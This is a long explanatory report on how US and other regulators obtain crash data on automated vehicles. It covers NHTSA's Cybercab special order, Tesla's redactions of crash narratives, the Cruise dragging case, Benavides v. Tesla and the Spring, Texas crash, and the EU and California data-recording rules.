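NHTSA moved faster and used a stronger tool when Tesla put the Cybercab into service. It opened audit query AQ26002, covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles, on 3 September 2026 and issued a special order a week later, with answers due by 30 September. NHTSA's *Special Order Directed to Tesla, Inc* (2026) required a responsible Tesla officer to swear that the company had searched its documents diligently and that its answers were complete and correct.

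Tesla faced the same civil penalties for failing to answer the 2025 audit query letter as for failing to answer the special order. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA orders Tesla to prove its Cybercab is legal to sell*, therefore draws too sharp a contrast by calling an audit query a request and a special order a legal demand. The special order does go further, because it requires an individual to swear to the answers and includes a warning that falsifying or withholding information can bring up to 15 years in prison.

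An agency can issue a special order without first sending an information request. In the Cybercab case, NHTSA demanded sworn answers seven days after opening the audit. In the case of the late reports, it took 37 days to send its first letter, and no special order appears to be public.

Several of the special order's 21 requests are much harder to answer with a general description than the questions about late reports. CarScoops' *NHTSA Wants Tesla To Explain What Made Cybercab Street Legal* (2026) describes three about temporary controls. NHTSA asked whether a person could drive the car with attached controls, whether Tesla had relied on them to certify it, and, if so, how Tesla could lawfully remove them. Federal law prohibits making required safety equipment inoperative. In another request, NHTSA quoted the rule that a driver must operate the service brakes with a foot control and asked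 how a car without a brake pedal complies.

Tesla says publicly that the Cybercab already meets the standards and needs no exemption. An exemption would limit how many it could make, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). Lambert notes that Tesla may argue that some rules written for human drivers do not apply to a car that drives itself. NHTSA asked Tesla to name those rules and justify each decision.

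NHTSA also demanded any evidence that the cars do not comply, including tests and analyses that Tesla considered invalid. This is a useful request for any regulator that cannot search a company's files itself. Suppose the Cybercab failed a braking test and an engineer rejected the result because a sensor was loose. If NHTSA had asked only for the basis of Tesla's certification, Tesla could have left that test out. Under this request, Tesla has to disclose the test and defend the engineer's decision.

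Tesla asked for eight more weeks, and NHTSA gave it until 30 October. Tesla then answered, but *Tesla Swears Cybercab Meets Federal Safety Standards* (Rivers, 2026) reported that the public version contained a single sentence: "The entirety of this file is confidential business information." *U.S. Safety Agency Sets Oct. 30 Deadline for Tesla Cybercab Answers* (EconoTimes, 2026) reported that NHTSA had announced no finding of a violation by 23 October, and no later finding appears to be public. Meanwhile, Tesla was planning to deliver the first Cybercabs to customers by the end of the year.

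The law may also change before the case ends. NHTSA is working on eight sets of rule changes for automated vehicles, including changes to the standards on brake pedals and mirrors, but the existing standards remain in force until it finishes. A new rule could make later Cybercabs legal without settling whether Tesla was entitled to certify the first ones.

### The company searches its own files

In both cases, Tesla decides where to look, which records are relevant and how to describe them. NHTSA can demand original documents and data, and can penalise Tesla for leaving them out, but it usually has to know or suspect first that something is missing.

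In a third investigation, into traffic violations by cars using "Full Self-Driving", much of the work fell to Tesla. The company needed to review thousands of records by hand to find incidents that might be relevant, Insurance Journal (2026) reported. NHTSA (2026) moved the deadline for some of the answers from 19 January to 23 February. Tesla had a reasonable case for more time because the original period included the holidays. But NHTSA may never learn of an incident that Tesla's reviewers judge irrelevant.

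The late reports raise doubts about Tesla's ability to find crashes in its own data. If its software failed to recognise certain crashes, a new search with the same software could miss them again. An officer could then swear in good faith that the company had searched diligently and that its list was complete. The threat of prison deters lying, but it would not prevent this kind of honest mistake.

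NHTSA could check Tesla's notice dates more directly by choosing 20 of the 123 reports and obtaining the unfiltered server records for those cars. If Tesla had kept them, the records would show when each signal arrived. Agency engineers could also watch Tesla run its search on cars that NHTSA already knows have crashed, and count how many the search finds. Both checks would take staff time and some knowledge of Tesla's systems, and a sample of 20 could miss a rare fault. But NHTSA would no longer have to rely on Tesla to choose the evidence for Tesla's explanation. The agency probably has the legal power to do this, since the law it cites in its letters authorises any investigation necessary to enforce the vehicle safety rules.

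## What did Tesla's redactions hide, and from whom?

NHTSA can read every Tesla crash report in full, but the public cannot. For most of a year after launching its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025, Tesla marked the narrative of every robotaxi crash as confidential. Waymo, Zoox and the other robotaxi operators published theirs, often in several paragraphs, according to Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 ‘Robotaxi’ crashes*. In May 2026 Tesla released all 17 narratives for crashes up to March, so anyone can now compare them with what people had guessed.

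### How a confidentiality claim works

Part 512 of title 49 of the Code of Federal Regulations, reproduced in eCFR's *Confidential Business Information* (2003), sets out how a company can ask NHTSA to keep part of a submission secret. The company sends a complete copy and a redacted one, and the agency discloses the redacted copy. If the company fears commercial harm, it must describe the harm and explain why it would be substantial. A company official must also certify, under penalty of perjury, that to the best of their knowledge the information has never become available outside the company.

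NHTSA's chief counsel then decides whether to accept the claim. The main grounds for accepting one are that the information is a trade secret, that releasing it would probably cause substantial competitive harm, or that releasing it would make it harder for NHTSA to obtain information in future. General assertions may not be enough. NHTSA presumes harm for a few kinds of material, such as blueprints and plans for future models, but not for crash narratives. If the chief counsel rejects a claim, the company has 20 working days to ask for reconsideration before NHTSA can normally publish the information.

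Even a weak claim can keep a company's information confidential for months, because properly claimed information stays confidential until the chief counsel rules. The chief counsel must rule within a "reasonable period", or within 20 working days if somebody requests the information under the Freedom of Information Act (FOIA), and can extend the 20-day deadline.

Even if a confidentiality claim is valid, NHTSA can give the redacted text to a committee of Congress (an individual senator does not count as one), to other federal agencies or to a court that orders its release. The head of NHTSA can also publish information about a possible defect if that would help the agency carry out the law on recalls. The redactions mainly keep the text from journalists, researchers, crash victims, competitors and, on NHTSA's reading of the law, state governments.

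### Tesla's case for secrecy

On 9 March 2026 Tesla asked NHTSA to keep data on eight reported incidents confidential. It argued that the material would reveal what its software can do, how its cars operate and transmit data, and how the company investigates incidents. Tesla had used the same wording in a December 2025 request covering 22 incidents. Both requests are part of the investigation of "Full Self-Driving" in poor visibility, which NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) moved to a more advanced stage in July. They therefore concern driver assistance and not the robotaxi narratives.

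Tesla's argument applies equally well to 22 incidents in December and eight different ones in March, which makes it close to the kind of general assertion that Part 512 discourages. Tesla was more specific in court. *The Washington Post* had sued NHTSA in 2024 for crash data on driver assistance, and Tesla argued that competitors could use the data to "assess the efficacy" of its hardware and software, The Drive reported. Competitors might also work out how many crashes involved each version, according to Engadget's *Tesla is trying to stop certain self-driving crash data becoming public*. That worry is plausible for version numbers, but it is harder to see what a competitor would learn about efficacy from a sentence about a truck running into a stopped car.

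According to FOIA Advisor's *Court opinions* (2026), the judge ruled on 25 March 2026 that NHTSA could withhold Tesla's narratives and version numbers. Those were probably the two fields Tesla cared about most. NHTSA had not justified withholding other manufacturers' data, or Tesla's entries on whether a car was within its operational design domain. The judge could not conclude that disclosing those entries would do harm, according to Mealey's *Partial Judgment Granted To Tesla In FOIA Dispute Over Vehicle Safety Records* (2026). The judge did not decide whether NHTSA could withhold exact crash locations, because weighing the privacy of the people involved required more information.

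Part of the judge's reasoning helps any company that has always been secretive. The test is how the particular company customarily treats the information, so it did not matter that other carmakers might publish the same thing. The judge also gave weight to the fact that NHTSA had "routinely" granted Tesla's confidentiality requests and that Tesla had come to rely on this. Each request that NHTSA grants therefore makes the next one easier to defend. NHTSA's chief counsel can break that pattern by rejecting future claims, and can revise an earlier decision if the facts have changed or the decision was wrong.

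Another requester had lost a similar case in September 2025, when the court upheld the withholding. He cited news stories and leaks as evidence that this type of information was no longer secret, but he did not dispute that Tesla customarily kept it private, according to the Justice Department's *Greenspan v. DOT* (2025).

### What the 17 narratives showed

Two months after the *Post* ruling, Tesla filed new versions of its robotaxi reports without the confidentiality marking. The ruling had not required this. The crashes happened in Austin between July 2025 and March 2026, and all involved Model Y cars with a safety monitor on board. They fall into five groups:

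| What happened | Crashes | Speed of the Tesla | Details |
|---|---|---|---|
| Another road user hit a stopped Tesla | 6 | 0 mph | An SUV, a car, a pickup truck, a bus, a scooter and a pedicab |
| An SUV hit a Tesla that was creeping forward | 1 | 2 mph | The safety monitor later reported pain and sought medical care |
| A dog or a reversing car made contact with a moving Tesla | 2 | 27 and 6 mph | The Tesla slowed and steered left both times |
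| The Tesla hit a fixed or parked object while driving itself | 6 | 1 to 18 mph | A chain, a trailer hitch, a pole, a parked tow truck and two curbs |
| A remote human operator drove the Tesla into an object | 2 | 8 and 9 mph | A metal fence and a construction barricade |

The average speed was 5.9 miles per hour, according to EVwire, which archived the reports. Two people had minor injuries, including the safety monitor in the slow-moving car.

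Electrek concluded that most of the crashes were not the software's fault. The count narrowly supports this, since somebody or something else ran into the Tesla in 9 of the 17. Adding the two crashes under remote control makes 11. But this count relies on Tesla's own descriptions. A car that brakes sharply for no reason and a car waiting at a red light are both "stopped" when a truck hits them from behind, and only the logs or video would show the difference.

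Before the release, people had to guess what had happened from the form's fixed fields, and some guessed badly. In the Fortune article *By Tesla's own math, it reveals that its robotaxis are 4x worse*, Gioino (2026) called a 17-mile-per-hour collision with a fixed object "perhaps most damning". According to the narrative, uneven pavement had punctured a tire, and the flat tire touched a curb as the car slowed to pull over. Gioino also described a July 2025 collision as a crash "into an SUV", but the SUV had run into the Tesla. He noted that Tesla had changed that report from property damage to an injury with hospital treatment. According to the narrative, the safety monitor did not report pain until later, which would be an innocent reason for the change.

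For the article's main comparison, Gioino divided an estimated 800,000 miles by 14 crashes, giving one crash per 57,000 miles, and compared that with Tesla's figure of one minor collision per 229,000 miles for an average driver. It would be unfair to exclude crashes caused by other people from the robotaxis' total alone, since other people cause many of the average driver's collisions too. But the 14 crashes include contacts such as a tire touching a curb at 2 miles per hour, which few human drivers would report to anyone. The robotaxis may well have been worse than human drivers, but the fourfold difference in these rates is not reliable evidence of how much worse.

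Tesla's redactions hid mistakes by its own cars as well as by other people. In six crashes the car hit something that was not moving. Excluding the one with the punctured tire leaves five, two of which happened while the car was reversing.

The most surprising fact the redactions hid was that remote operators were driving in two of the crashes. In July 2025 a car would not move forward, so the safety monitor asked for help. A remote operator took over and drove it over a curb and into a fence. In January 2026 an operator who had taken over to help with navigation hit a barricade. Remote staff at other companies typically advise the software and do not drive the car, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. A reader of the redacted reports would naturally have blamed the software for both crashes, and would not have known that Tesla's backup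 for a stuck car could itself cause a crash.

In May 2026 a remotely operated Tesla hit a tree stump in Houston. It was the third such crash but the first that Tesla had coded as remote operation in the report's fixed fields, according to Electrek's *Tesla remote operator crashed a ‘Robotaxi’ in Houston, NHTSA data shows* (2026). NHTSA staff who read the narratives of the two earlier crashes would have known about the remote operators, but staff who searched only by code would have missed them.

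### Why the senators still complained

In June 2026, a month after the release, Senators Markey and Blumenthal asked NHTSA in a letter from the Office of Senator Markey why it let Tesla redact "all details" of its crashes. The letter was about crashes involving "Full Self-Driving", which is Level 2 driver assistance in privately owned cars, and the release covered only robotaxi reports, so the two don't conflict. The senators were right that Tesla's driver-assistance reports were still redacted, but "all details" was an exaggeration because some fields in those reports are public.

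In *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data*, Lambert (2026) found in September that Tesla has redacted the narrative in 99.9 percent of its driver-assistance reports. In virtually all of them, Tesla also redacts the software version and the operating-area field, which the judge said NHTSA had not justified withholding. Tesla accounts for nearly 4,000 reports, about 85 percent of the industry's total, although its customers probably also drive the most miles with such systems. GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota redact almost none of their narratives.

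The split between readable robotaxi records and redacted driver-assistance records continued through the autumn. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a readable summary of a September robotaxi incident in Dallas, in which a car drove over a pothole and a rider said they had sought medical care. In November, Hill and Parkinson (2026) were still writing about redacted driver-assistance records in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

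Tesla weakened its argument for withholding the other narratives when it published the robotaxi ones. If a description of a robotaxi hitting a pole reveals nothing valuable, a similar description of a customer's car probably doesn't either. Tesla could reply that 17 narratives reveal little about its software, while thousands sorted by version would reveal a lot. That would justify withholding the version numbers but is a weak reason to withhold every narrative.

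### What outside readers can add

NHTSA already has the full text, so outside readers are most useful when they know something the agency does not or when they check the agency's own work.

Lambert combines NHTSA's reports with local news. The unredacted fields include the city, month, type of road, vehicle, speed before the crash and time of day in Coordinated Universal Time. Lambert converts the time to local time and checks that it matches the time the police gave, and that the place, car and death also match. One match was a fatal crash in Clute, Texas, that police had called a medical episode. Lambert (2026) reported in *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was active in strange fatal crash* that Tesla's filing listed driver assistance as "verified engaged" at 104 miles per hour.

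NHTSA already knew the system was on, but the police and the driver's family may not have. The match gives investigators a reason to ask for the car's data, which they might not otherwise have thought to do. It does not show that the software caused the crash, since a driver who collapses could still be pressing the accelerator.

Two other matched crashes may form a pattern. In October 2025 a Tesla Model 3 stopped in a live lane of a Florida freeway, and another did the same in Arizona. Other vehicles hit both cars from behind, and both drivers died. Tesla's reports confirm that driver assistance was engaged and that the cars were at 0 miles per hour (Popa, 2026, *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*). Tesla redacted the narratives, so outsiders cannot read its explanation of why the cars stopped. It also hid the version numbers, so it is hard to tell whether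 both cars were running the same software. At Tesla's request, the Dutch regulator also sealed its safety review of the supervised version of "Full Self-Driving", which it approved in April 2026.

People who were at a crash can also correct a narrative, but only if they can read it. The driver of the SUV that hit a robotaxi in July 2025 may remember the collision differently, but could not dispute Tesla's version until Tesla published it ten months later.

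Outsiders have also had to check NHTSA's own conclusions. After a fatal Autopilot crash in 2016, the agency reported that crash rates in Teslas had fallen once the company added Autosteer, the steering part of the system. According to Salon (2019), a skeptical researcher asked for the underlying data, then sued and won after NHTSA refused. NHTSA had the full data, but without the lawsuit nobody else could have tested its conclusion.

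Publishing narratives might lead companies to write shorter ones. This effect is probably small, because the robotaxi operators that always published theirs still wrote several paragraphs about each crash. But if Tesla wrote only that the two cars had come to a stop on the freeway, anyone reading the published text would still need the logs and the video to find out why.

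## What happened when recorded data was set beside the company's account?

In 2023 a Cruise robotaxi dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. In 2019 a Tesla on Autopilot killed a woman in Florida, and in 2021 another Tesla crashed and caught fire in Texas, killing both men inside. In each case someone eventually compared the recorded data with the first account of the crash. The data hurt Cruise in the San Francisco case and Tesla in the Florida case, but helped Tesla in the Texas case.

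These crashes show how a record gets from a car to an investigator and what can go wrong on the way. They are well documented because somebody recovered the data, so they cannot show how often companies' accounts are wrong or how often the data is never recovered.

### Cruise in San Francisco

The fullest account is a report by the law firm Quinn Emanuel. Cruise (2024) commissioned it and filed it with a California regulator, along with a reconstruction by the engineering consultancy Exponent. On the evening of 2 October 2023, a human driver in a Nissan hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi hit her at 18.6 miles per hour and stopped for less than a tenth of a second. It then pulled forward about 20 feet with her underneath.

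Early news stories blamed the robotaxi and left out the Nissan, whose driver had fled. Cruise had a 14-second clip of the Nissan hitting the woman, and its executives spent the night trying to correct the stories. The company told reporters that its car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The staff who drafted that statement did not know it was wrong, but Cruise kept using it into the next afternoon, hours after senior leaders had discussed the car dragging the woman.

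The car had also recorded a 45-second video from nine cameras, which showed the dragging. Police could have impounded the car that night, but they let Cruise take it in exchange for a copy of the 14-second clip, which does not show the dragging. At 3:45 a.m. an engineer worked out from other data that the car had moved with the woman under it, and told colleagues in an internal chat channel. More than 100 employees had this information before Cruise briefed any officials.

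Cruise planned to play the full video at each briefing, let "the video speak for itself" and wait for questions. The agencies came away with very different information:

| Agency | What Cruise said about the dragging | What officials saw on 3 October | When they got the full video |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco mayor's office | Nothing | The full video, with connection problems | Did not ask for more |
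| NHTSA | Nothing in the meeting or in the first two written reports | A video that failed before the dragging | 1:40 p.m. that day |
| California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | Nothing | Disputed | 13 October |
| City transport, police and fire officials | Confirmed it when they asked | The full video, up to six times | Watched it in the meeting |
| California Public Utilities Commission | Nothing by phone; a later written answer mentioned the pull-over but not the dragging | Nothing; Cruise says it offered the video, and the commission's analyst denies it | 19 October |

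In an email before the meeting, NHTSA said it wanted to hear how the car had moved "following impact" and whether the car or its remote staff could tell that somebody was trapped. Notes from Cruise's preparation show that a company lawyer considered the car's second movement the "biggest issue candidly". At the meeting, the video kept freezing, and at least two people who attended said the engineer playing it paused after the first impact to take questions and never resumed. Nobody from Cruise told NHTSA what it had missed.

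Most of the Cruise staff who could remember the 3 October meeting with the DMV said they had played the full video, though with glitches. The DMV said the footage ended when the car first stopped, and one Cruise employee agreed. A forensic examination of the engineer's computer did not establish which account was right. Ten days later Cruise showed the DMV a different video, without the low front camera views that showed the dragging best, and an official reportedly asked where the nine-camera version was. The question suggests that the DMV had seen the nine-camera video at the first meeting, but not that the video had played to the end.

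The footage was clear enough for viewers at the city officials' meeting to notice that the car had moved again after stopping. The video played without interruption, and a fire official asked whether the car had stopped and then moved again. A Cruise employee who was also seeing the video for the first time called the movement "very obvious". At the other meetings, the connection was poor and the presenter did not explain what officials were seeing. Cruise had also introduced the crash as one caused by a hit-and-run driver, which drew attention to the Nissan. One DMV official asked for a replay to study the pedestrian's behavior, and others reportedly looked away in shock.

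Two Cruise employees recalled telling the DMV that the car had gone into a "minimal risk condition", a regulatory term for a controlled stop. Anyone hearing that term could hardly have inferred that a woman was under the car. NHTSA discovered that the car had dragged her only when it examined its own copy of the video.

Cruise filed its first written report about an hour after sending NHTSA the video. On the form, NHTSA asks for "pre-crash, crash, and post-crash details", but Cruise's narrative left out the dragging. The paralegal who drafted it did not know the dragging had happened. Lawyers changed "launching the pedestrian" to "deflecting the pedestrian" but did not add the dragging. The paralegal filed the ten-day report with the same narrative, without legal review. Cruise did not describe the dragging until 3 November, after its owner, General Motors, urged it to.

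NHTSA treated both omissions as violations, although it had received the video before the first report. This was reasonable, because NHTSA's staff cannot watch a video of every crash and need the narrative to decide which ones to examine. In a September 2024 consent order, Cruise agreed to pay $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier crash reports and added missing details to four of them. For two years it had to report mileage by postal code, which NHTSA's general crash reporting rules do not require.

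The video showed that the car had dragged the woman, but Exponent needed the logs to explain why. The car's sensors had lost track of her, so its software recorded a side impact and had the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop. The car was already in the outermost lane, but an error in its map led it to keep going. It stopped because one wheel was turning differently from the others, and the software never detected the person underneath.

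Exponent also found, in Cruise's favor, that a human driver would probably have hit the woman too. But an attentive human would have noticed the impact and checked before driving on. Investigators could not establish from the records exactly what Cruise's remote staff had seen that night, according to Fortune (2024).

The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise then stopped driverless operations everywhere, recalled 950 vehicles and cut 24 percent of its staff. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024. Losing its permits probably cost Cruise far more than the fines.

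It is less clear whether Cruise meant to deceive anyone. Quinn Emanuel concluded that the evidence did not establish an intent to mislead regulators, partly because Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video the same day. However, there was second-hand evidence that two senior employees were relieved when the DMV did not notice the dragging. The firm was working for Cruise and General Motors, and it interviewed no regulators. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) pointed out that its report does not cover General Motors' internal discussions.

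In November 2024 Cruise admitted to a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and agreed to pay a $500,000 fine (U.S. Attorney's Office, Northern District of California, *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). That admission goes further than the law firm's conclusion. But Cruise made it as part of a deal to avoid prosecution, and the prosecutors' summary contains no new evidence of what any particular employee intended.

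### Benavides v. Tesla in Florida

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo with Autopilot engaged when he bent down to look for his phone. The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing beside the SUV, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla has said its technology had nothing to do with the crash (Fortune, 2025).

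Angulo and the family of Benavides Leon sued. In May 2023 they began asking Tesla for the crash data and for an "augmented video", which shows what the car's software was detecting and commanding. Tesla needed a "snapshot" to make one, the package of data that a car's Autopilot computer compiles after a crash and sends to the company. Tesla produced camera footage and some logs but said the car had never sent the snapshot.

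The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025) describes how Tesla concluded that no snapshot had arrived. Tesla's system normally indexes an incoming snapshot by the computer's identification number, unpacks it and stores the files under a trip number. Tesla searched for both numbers and found neither.

The Florida Highway Patrol had the car's computers, and the plaintiffs obtained them in August 2024. Both sides inspected them that October, and Tesla recovered more log data but no snapshot. The plaintiffs' experts then examined the Autopilot computer's data, recovered the entire deleted snapshot and found that the car had sent it to Tesla after the crash. Tesla had held the data on its servers all along. The car uploaded the snapshot within about three minutes of the crash and then deleted its own copy, according to Electrek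 (2025), which drew on the trial transcript.

The plaintiffs accused Tesla of hiding the data, trying to destroy it and steering the highway patrol away from asking for it. "We didn't think we had it, and we found out we did," Tesla's lawyer said, The Spokesman-Review reported. Judge Beth Bloom found insufficient evidence that Tesla had deliberately withheld anything. She called the failure to produce the data negligent and ordered Tesla to pay the plaintiffs' related legal and expert costs.

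Electrek had reported that Judge Michael Robinson found "willful" violations by Tesla in a Florida death case separate from the one that led to the $243M verdict. Its later article, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, wrongly said that the trial judge in the $243M case had sanctioned Tesla for those violations in October 2025.

If Tesla's failure was an honest mistake, sworn answers to NHTSA would not prevent others like it. Tesla told the court that it had searched diligently. The plaintiffs found the snapshot only because they had the car's computer, their own experts and a reason to spend the money.

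The plaintiffs used the recovered data to argue about what the car had detected. According to Quimbee's case summary, *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc*, Autopilot had detected the stop sign and the parked SUV. The plaintiffs also said the additional logs showed the radar picking up the SUV from more than 350 feet away. At 62 miles per hour, the car would have covered that distance in just under four seconds. Firm braking, at the rate used in the earlier cyclist example, would have stopped it in about 210 feet. But a radar detection does not mean the software had recognized an obstacle it should brake for. Tesla also argued that McGee had overridden Autopilot by pressing the accelerator.

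In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent liable. It ordered the company to pay $42.5 million in compensation and $200 million in punitive damages, according to Insurance Journal's *Digging Into Tesla’s Liability in Crash Case* (2025). Tesla had earlier refused to settle for $60 million. The jury also heard how Tesla had marketed Autopilot, so it is unclear how much the snapshot affected the verdict.

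Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026), which filed a brief supporting Tesla in July, lists the case as pending. Florida, Alabama and Georgia also asked the court to overturn the verdict or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation. If the court based that limit on Tesla's share of the compensation, it would cut the punitive award to about $128 million.

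### The empty driver's seat in Spring, Texas

On 17 April 2021 a Tesla Model S left the road in Spring, near Houston, hit a tree and caught fire. Rescuers found nobody behind the wheel, and police said nobody had been driving. Many people concluded that the two men in the car had left the driving to Autopilot. Elon Musk wrote two days later that the logs recovered so far showed Autopilot had not been on. He was right, but Tesla had an interest in saying so, and outsiders could not check the logs.

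Investigators at the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which does not regulate carmakers, found the first evidence against the police account within weeks. Home security video showed the owner getting into the driver's seat, and The Drive's *NTSB Reports Tesla Model S Owner Killed in Fiery April Crash Got* contrasted this with the earlier claims. The video did not prove that he stayed there, since he could have changed seats on the way.

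The better evidence came from the wreck. The fire had damaged the event data recorder, but the NTSB's laboratory repaired it, according to an agency statement that Rella quoted. In October, NTSB (2021) reported that both front seats had been occupied during the crash and that an impact had damaged the steering wheel. The recorder showed that the driver's seat belt was fastened and that somebody had pressed the accelerator almost to the floor. The car had reached 67 mph in a 30 mph zone.

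The NTSB took a matching car to the crash site to find out whether Autopilot could have been on. NTSB (2021) reported in May that the car's cruise control would work there. But Autopilot also needs automatic steering, and the road had no lane lines for the steering to follow. The agency concluded in its final report of February 2023 that the driver had apparently moved to the back seat after the crash, as Fortune (2023) reported. It attributed the crash to speeding and to the driver's drinking, made worse by sedating antihistamines.

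Tesla needed this independent confirmation far more than it needed its own statement, but it waited six months for the recorder findings and almost two years for the final report.

### Relying on the manufacturer to decode the data

Federal law allows NTSB investigators to enter an accident site, examine and test the wreckage and inspect related records, so they can take a recorder without waiting for the company to offer it. But much of a modern car's data is in the manufacturer's own format, so the NTSB often needs the manufacturer's help to read it. The agency normally makes the companies involved "parties" to the investigation. They supply engineers and technical information, but the NTSB does not let lawyers or anyone representing insurers or people with claims take part.

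Making a carmaker a party to a crash investigation gives the NTSB expertise that it could not easily maintain for every make of car. It also lets a company with a lot to lose help interpret the evidence and learn early what investigators are finding. Tesla published its own account of a fatal Autopilot crash in Mountain View, California, while the NTSB was still investigating. The NTSB removed Tesla as a party for this in April 2018, though it still needed the company's data.

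An event data recorder is easier for outsiders to read because it stores a short, fairly standard set of measurements, such as speed, pedal position and seat-belt use. Autopilot's snapshots are more detailed and harder to interpret, and Tesla typically makes the augmented videos from them. The plaintiffs' experts in Florida made their own videos, so outsiders can do this work, but few crashes justify the cost.

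Investigators can check a manufacturer's interpretation of the data against evidence the manufacturer does not control, as the NTSB did in Texas with the security video, the bent steering wheel and the test car. An outside expert does not provide the same check if the company supplies all the data. Exponent inspected the Cruise robotaxi but relied on Cruise for the logs, and said it could not guarantee they were accurate or complete.

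Reading the data a second time also requires somebody to keep the hardware. Insurance Journal reported that after the Benavides verdict, the lawyer Mike Nelson advised Tesla owners to tell their insurer to hold on to a wrecked car until they know what happened. In the Florida case, the experts could recover the snapshot because the car's computers still existed more than five years after the crash.

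## Which vehicle regulators can obtain driving data directly?

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) received the full video of the Cruise crash eleven days after it happened. Under rules adopted on 28 April 2026, the DMV can demand such footage from any company with a permit to deploy automated vehicles in the state. Elsewhere, the European Union specifies what data an automated car must store, UK law provides for search warrants, and China wants cars to send data to the authorities as they drive.

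### California

The California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* requires each vehicle to carry a recorder that captures sensor data from at least the 30 seconds before a collision. The data must be stored in a read-only format and be extractable with a commercially available tool, and the manufacturer must keep it for three years.

After a collision, the DMV can ask for camera footage marked with the objects the software was tracking, plots of the car's distance from them, and the braking and steering commands. In the invented cyclist crash, these records would show the late braking and the software's trouble identifying the cyclist. But the required recording ends at the impact, so it would not cover what Cruise's car did next, which was to drag the pedestrian. The DMV can also request later footage, but the recorder rule does not require the car to record any.

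Even without a crash, the DMV can ask about traffic violations, system failures or a credible report from the public, including one posted online. Since 1 July 2026, police officers have also been able to issue a notice when an automated vehicle appears to break a traffic law. The company must forward the notice to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer saw a danger to others.

A company has a "reasonable time" to answer most information requests, which leaves some room to stall. The DMV can shorten the time if it suspects an imminent hazard. If a company fails to answer as specified, the DMV can suspend or revoke its permit, normally after 30 days' notice, or restrict where and when its cars operate. It can act immediately if the company has misrepresented safety information. Cruise's collapse after its suspension suggests that robotaxi operators will take this threat more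 seriously than a fine.

Companies must also send the DMV the full content of every California crash report they file under NHTSA's Standing General Order, so the state gets the narratives that NHTSA says it cannot share with state governments. If NHTSA rescinds its order, the June 2025 reporting requirements will still apply in California. Companies must also report mileage every quarter and confirm when they have had no collisions, neither of which NHTSA requires.

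These powers do not cover Level 2 driver assistance, so they would not help the DMV investigate a privately owned Tesla using "Full Self-Driving". The DMV also chose not to collect some data. According to California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), it stopped requiring test operators to report every time the automated mode was switched off, because it learned little about safety from routine and precautionary cases. It also asks companies to describe their safety case, the structured argument that their system is safe, but does not require all the supporting evidence, which "may be highly technical and voluminous". The DMV expects to fill gaps with information requests, but it can do so only when its staff notice them.

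### What a storage system for automated driving records

The UN and EU rules rely on a data storage system for automated driving. TRL, a British transport research company, compares it to an aircraft's black box in *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval*. The storage system logs timestamped events so that investigators can reconstruct what the automated system did.

The UN rule for conventional event data recorders excludes the date, time and location, the vehicle's identity and information about the driver. Investigators can learn from such a recorder how hard a car braked, but they need the automated driving log to learn whether the software was in control and whether it had requested help from a remote operator.

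*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) requires fully automated vehicles to log 17 kinds of event, including switching the system on or off, messages to and from a remote operator, emergency manoeuvres, collisions, failures and lane changes. For each event, the vehicle stores the date, time, GPS position, software version and, where appropriate, the reason. Investigators must be able to retrieve the log after a serious impact, even without the car's main power, and read it through a standard port. The manufacturer must protect the log against tampering and supply instructions for accessing it. Investigators should therefore depend less on the manufacturer than the NTSB did when it needed Tesla's help to decode data.

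The log contains little detail, though, because the list includes no video or sensor data. In the cyclist crash, it would show that the software was driving, began an emergency manoeuvre and hit something, but not that the cyclist had been in view for four seconds. The timestamps need only be in whole seconds, so the log might not distinguish braking 0.3 seconds before impact from braking one second before. The conventional recorder could supply the speed and braking, but neither device would show why the software reacted late.

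The regulation sets no retention period. When the memory is full, the car overwrites the oldest entries, unless other rules on data availability prevent it. The Commission recommends room for 2,500 entries, which it equates to six months of use, or about 14 entries a day. A robotaxi that logged 50 events a day would fill the memory in 50 days, so an authority that asked for the log three months after an incident could find that the entries from the incident had been overwritten.

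Under the EU's recording rules, too, who may obtain the log depends on other EU and national laws. Separately, manufacturers must give the authorities that approve vehicles data on how the system performs in service. The regulation defines this as data the manufacturer reports as evidence of the system's safety performance, so the manufacturer still selects much of it.

So far these rules have applied to a limited number of vehicles, because EU law allowed manufacturers to register at most 1,500 fully automated vehicles of each type a year. In March 2026, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* lifted that limit for cars that park themselves but left the recording rules unchanged.

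The UN vehicle forum adopted a broader regulation on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). It is now UN Regulation No. 185, but governments can still object. An April correction to the draft required images from seven seconds before a triggering event to seven seconds after it, according to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. Such images would have shown at least the start of the dragging in the Cruise crash. The final requirement may differ, because negotiators amended the recording specifications again before the June vote (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

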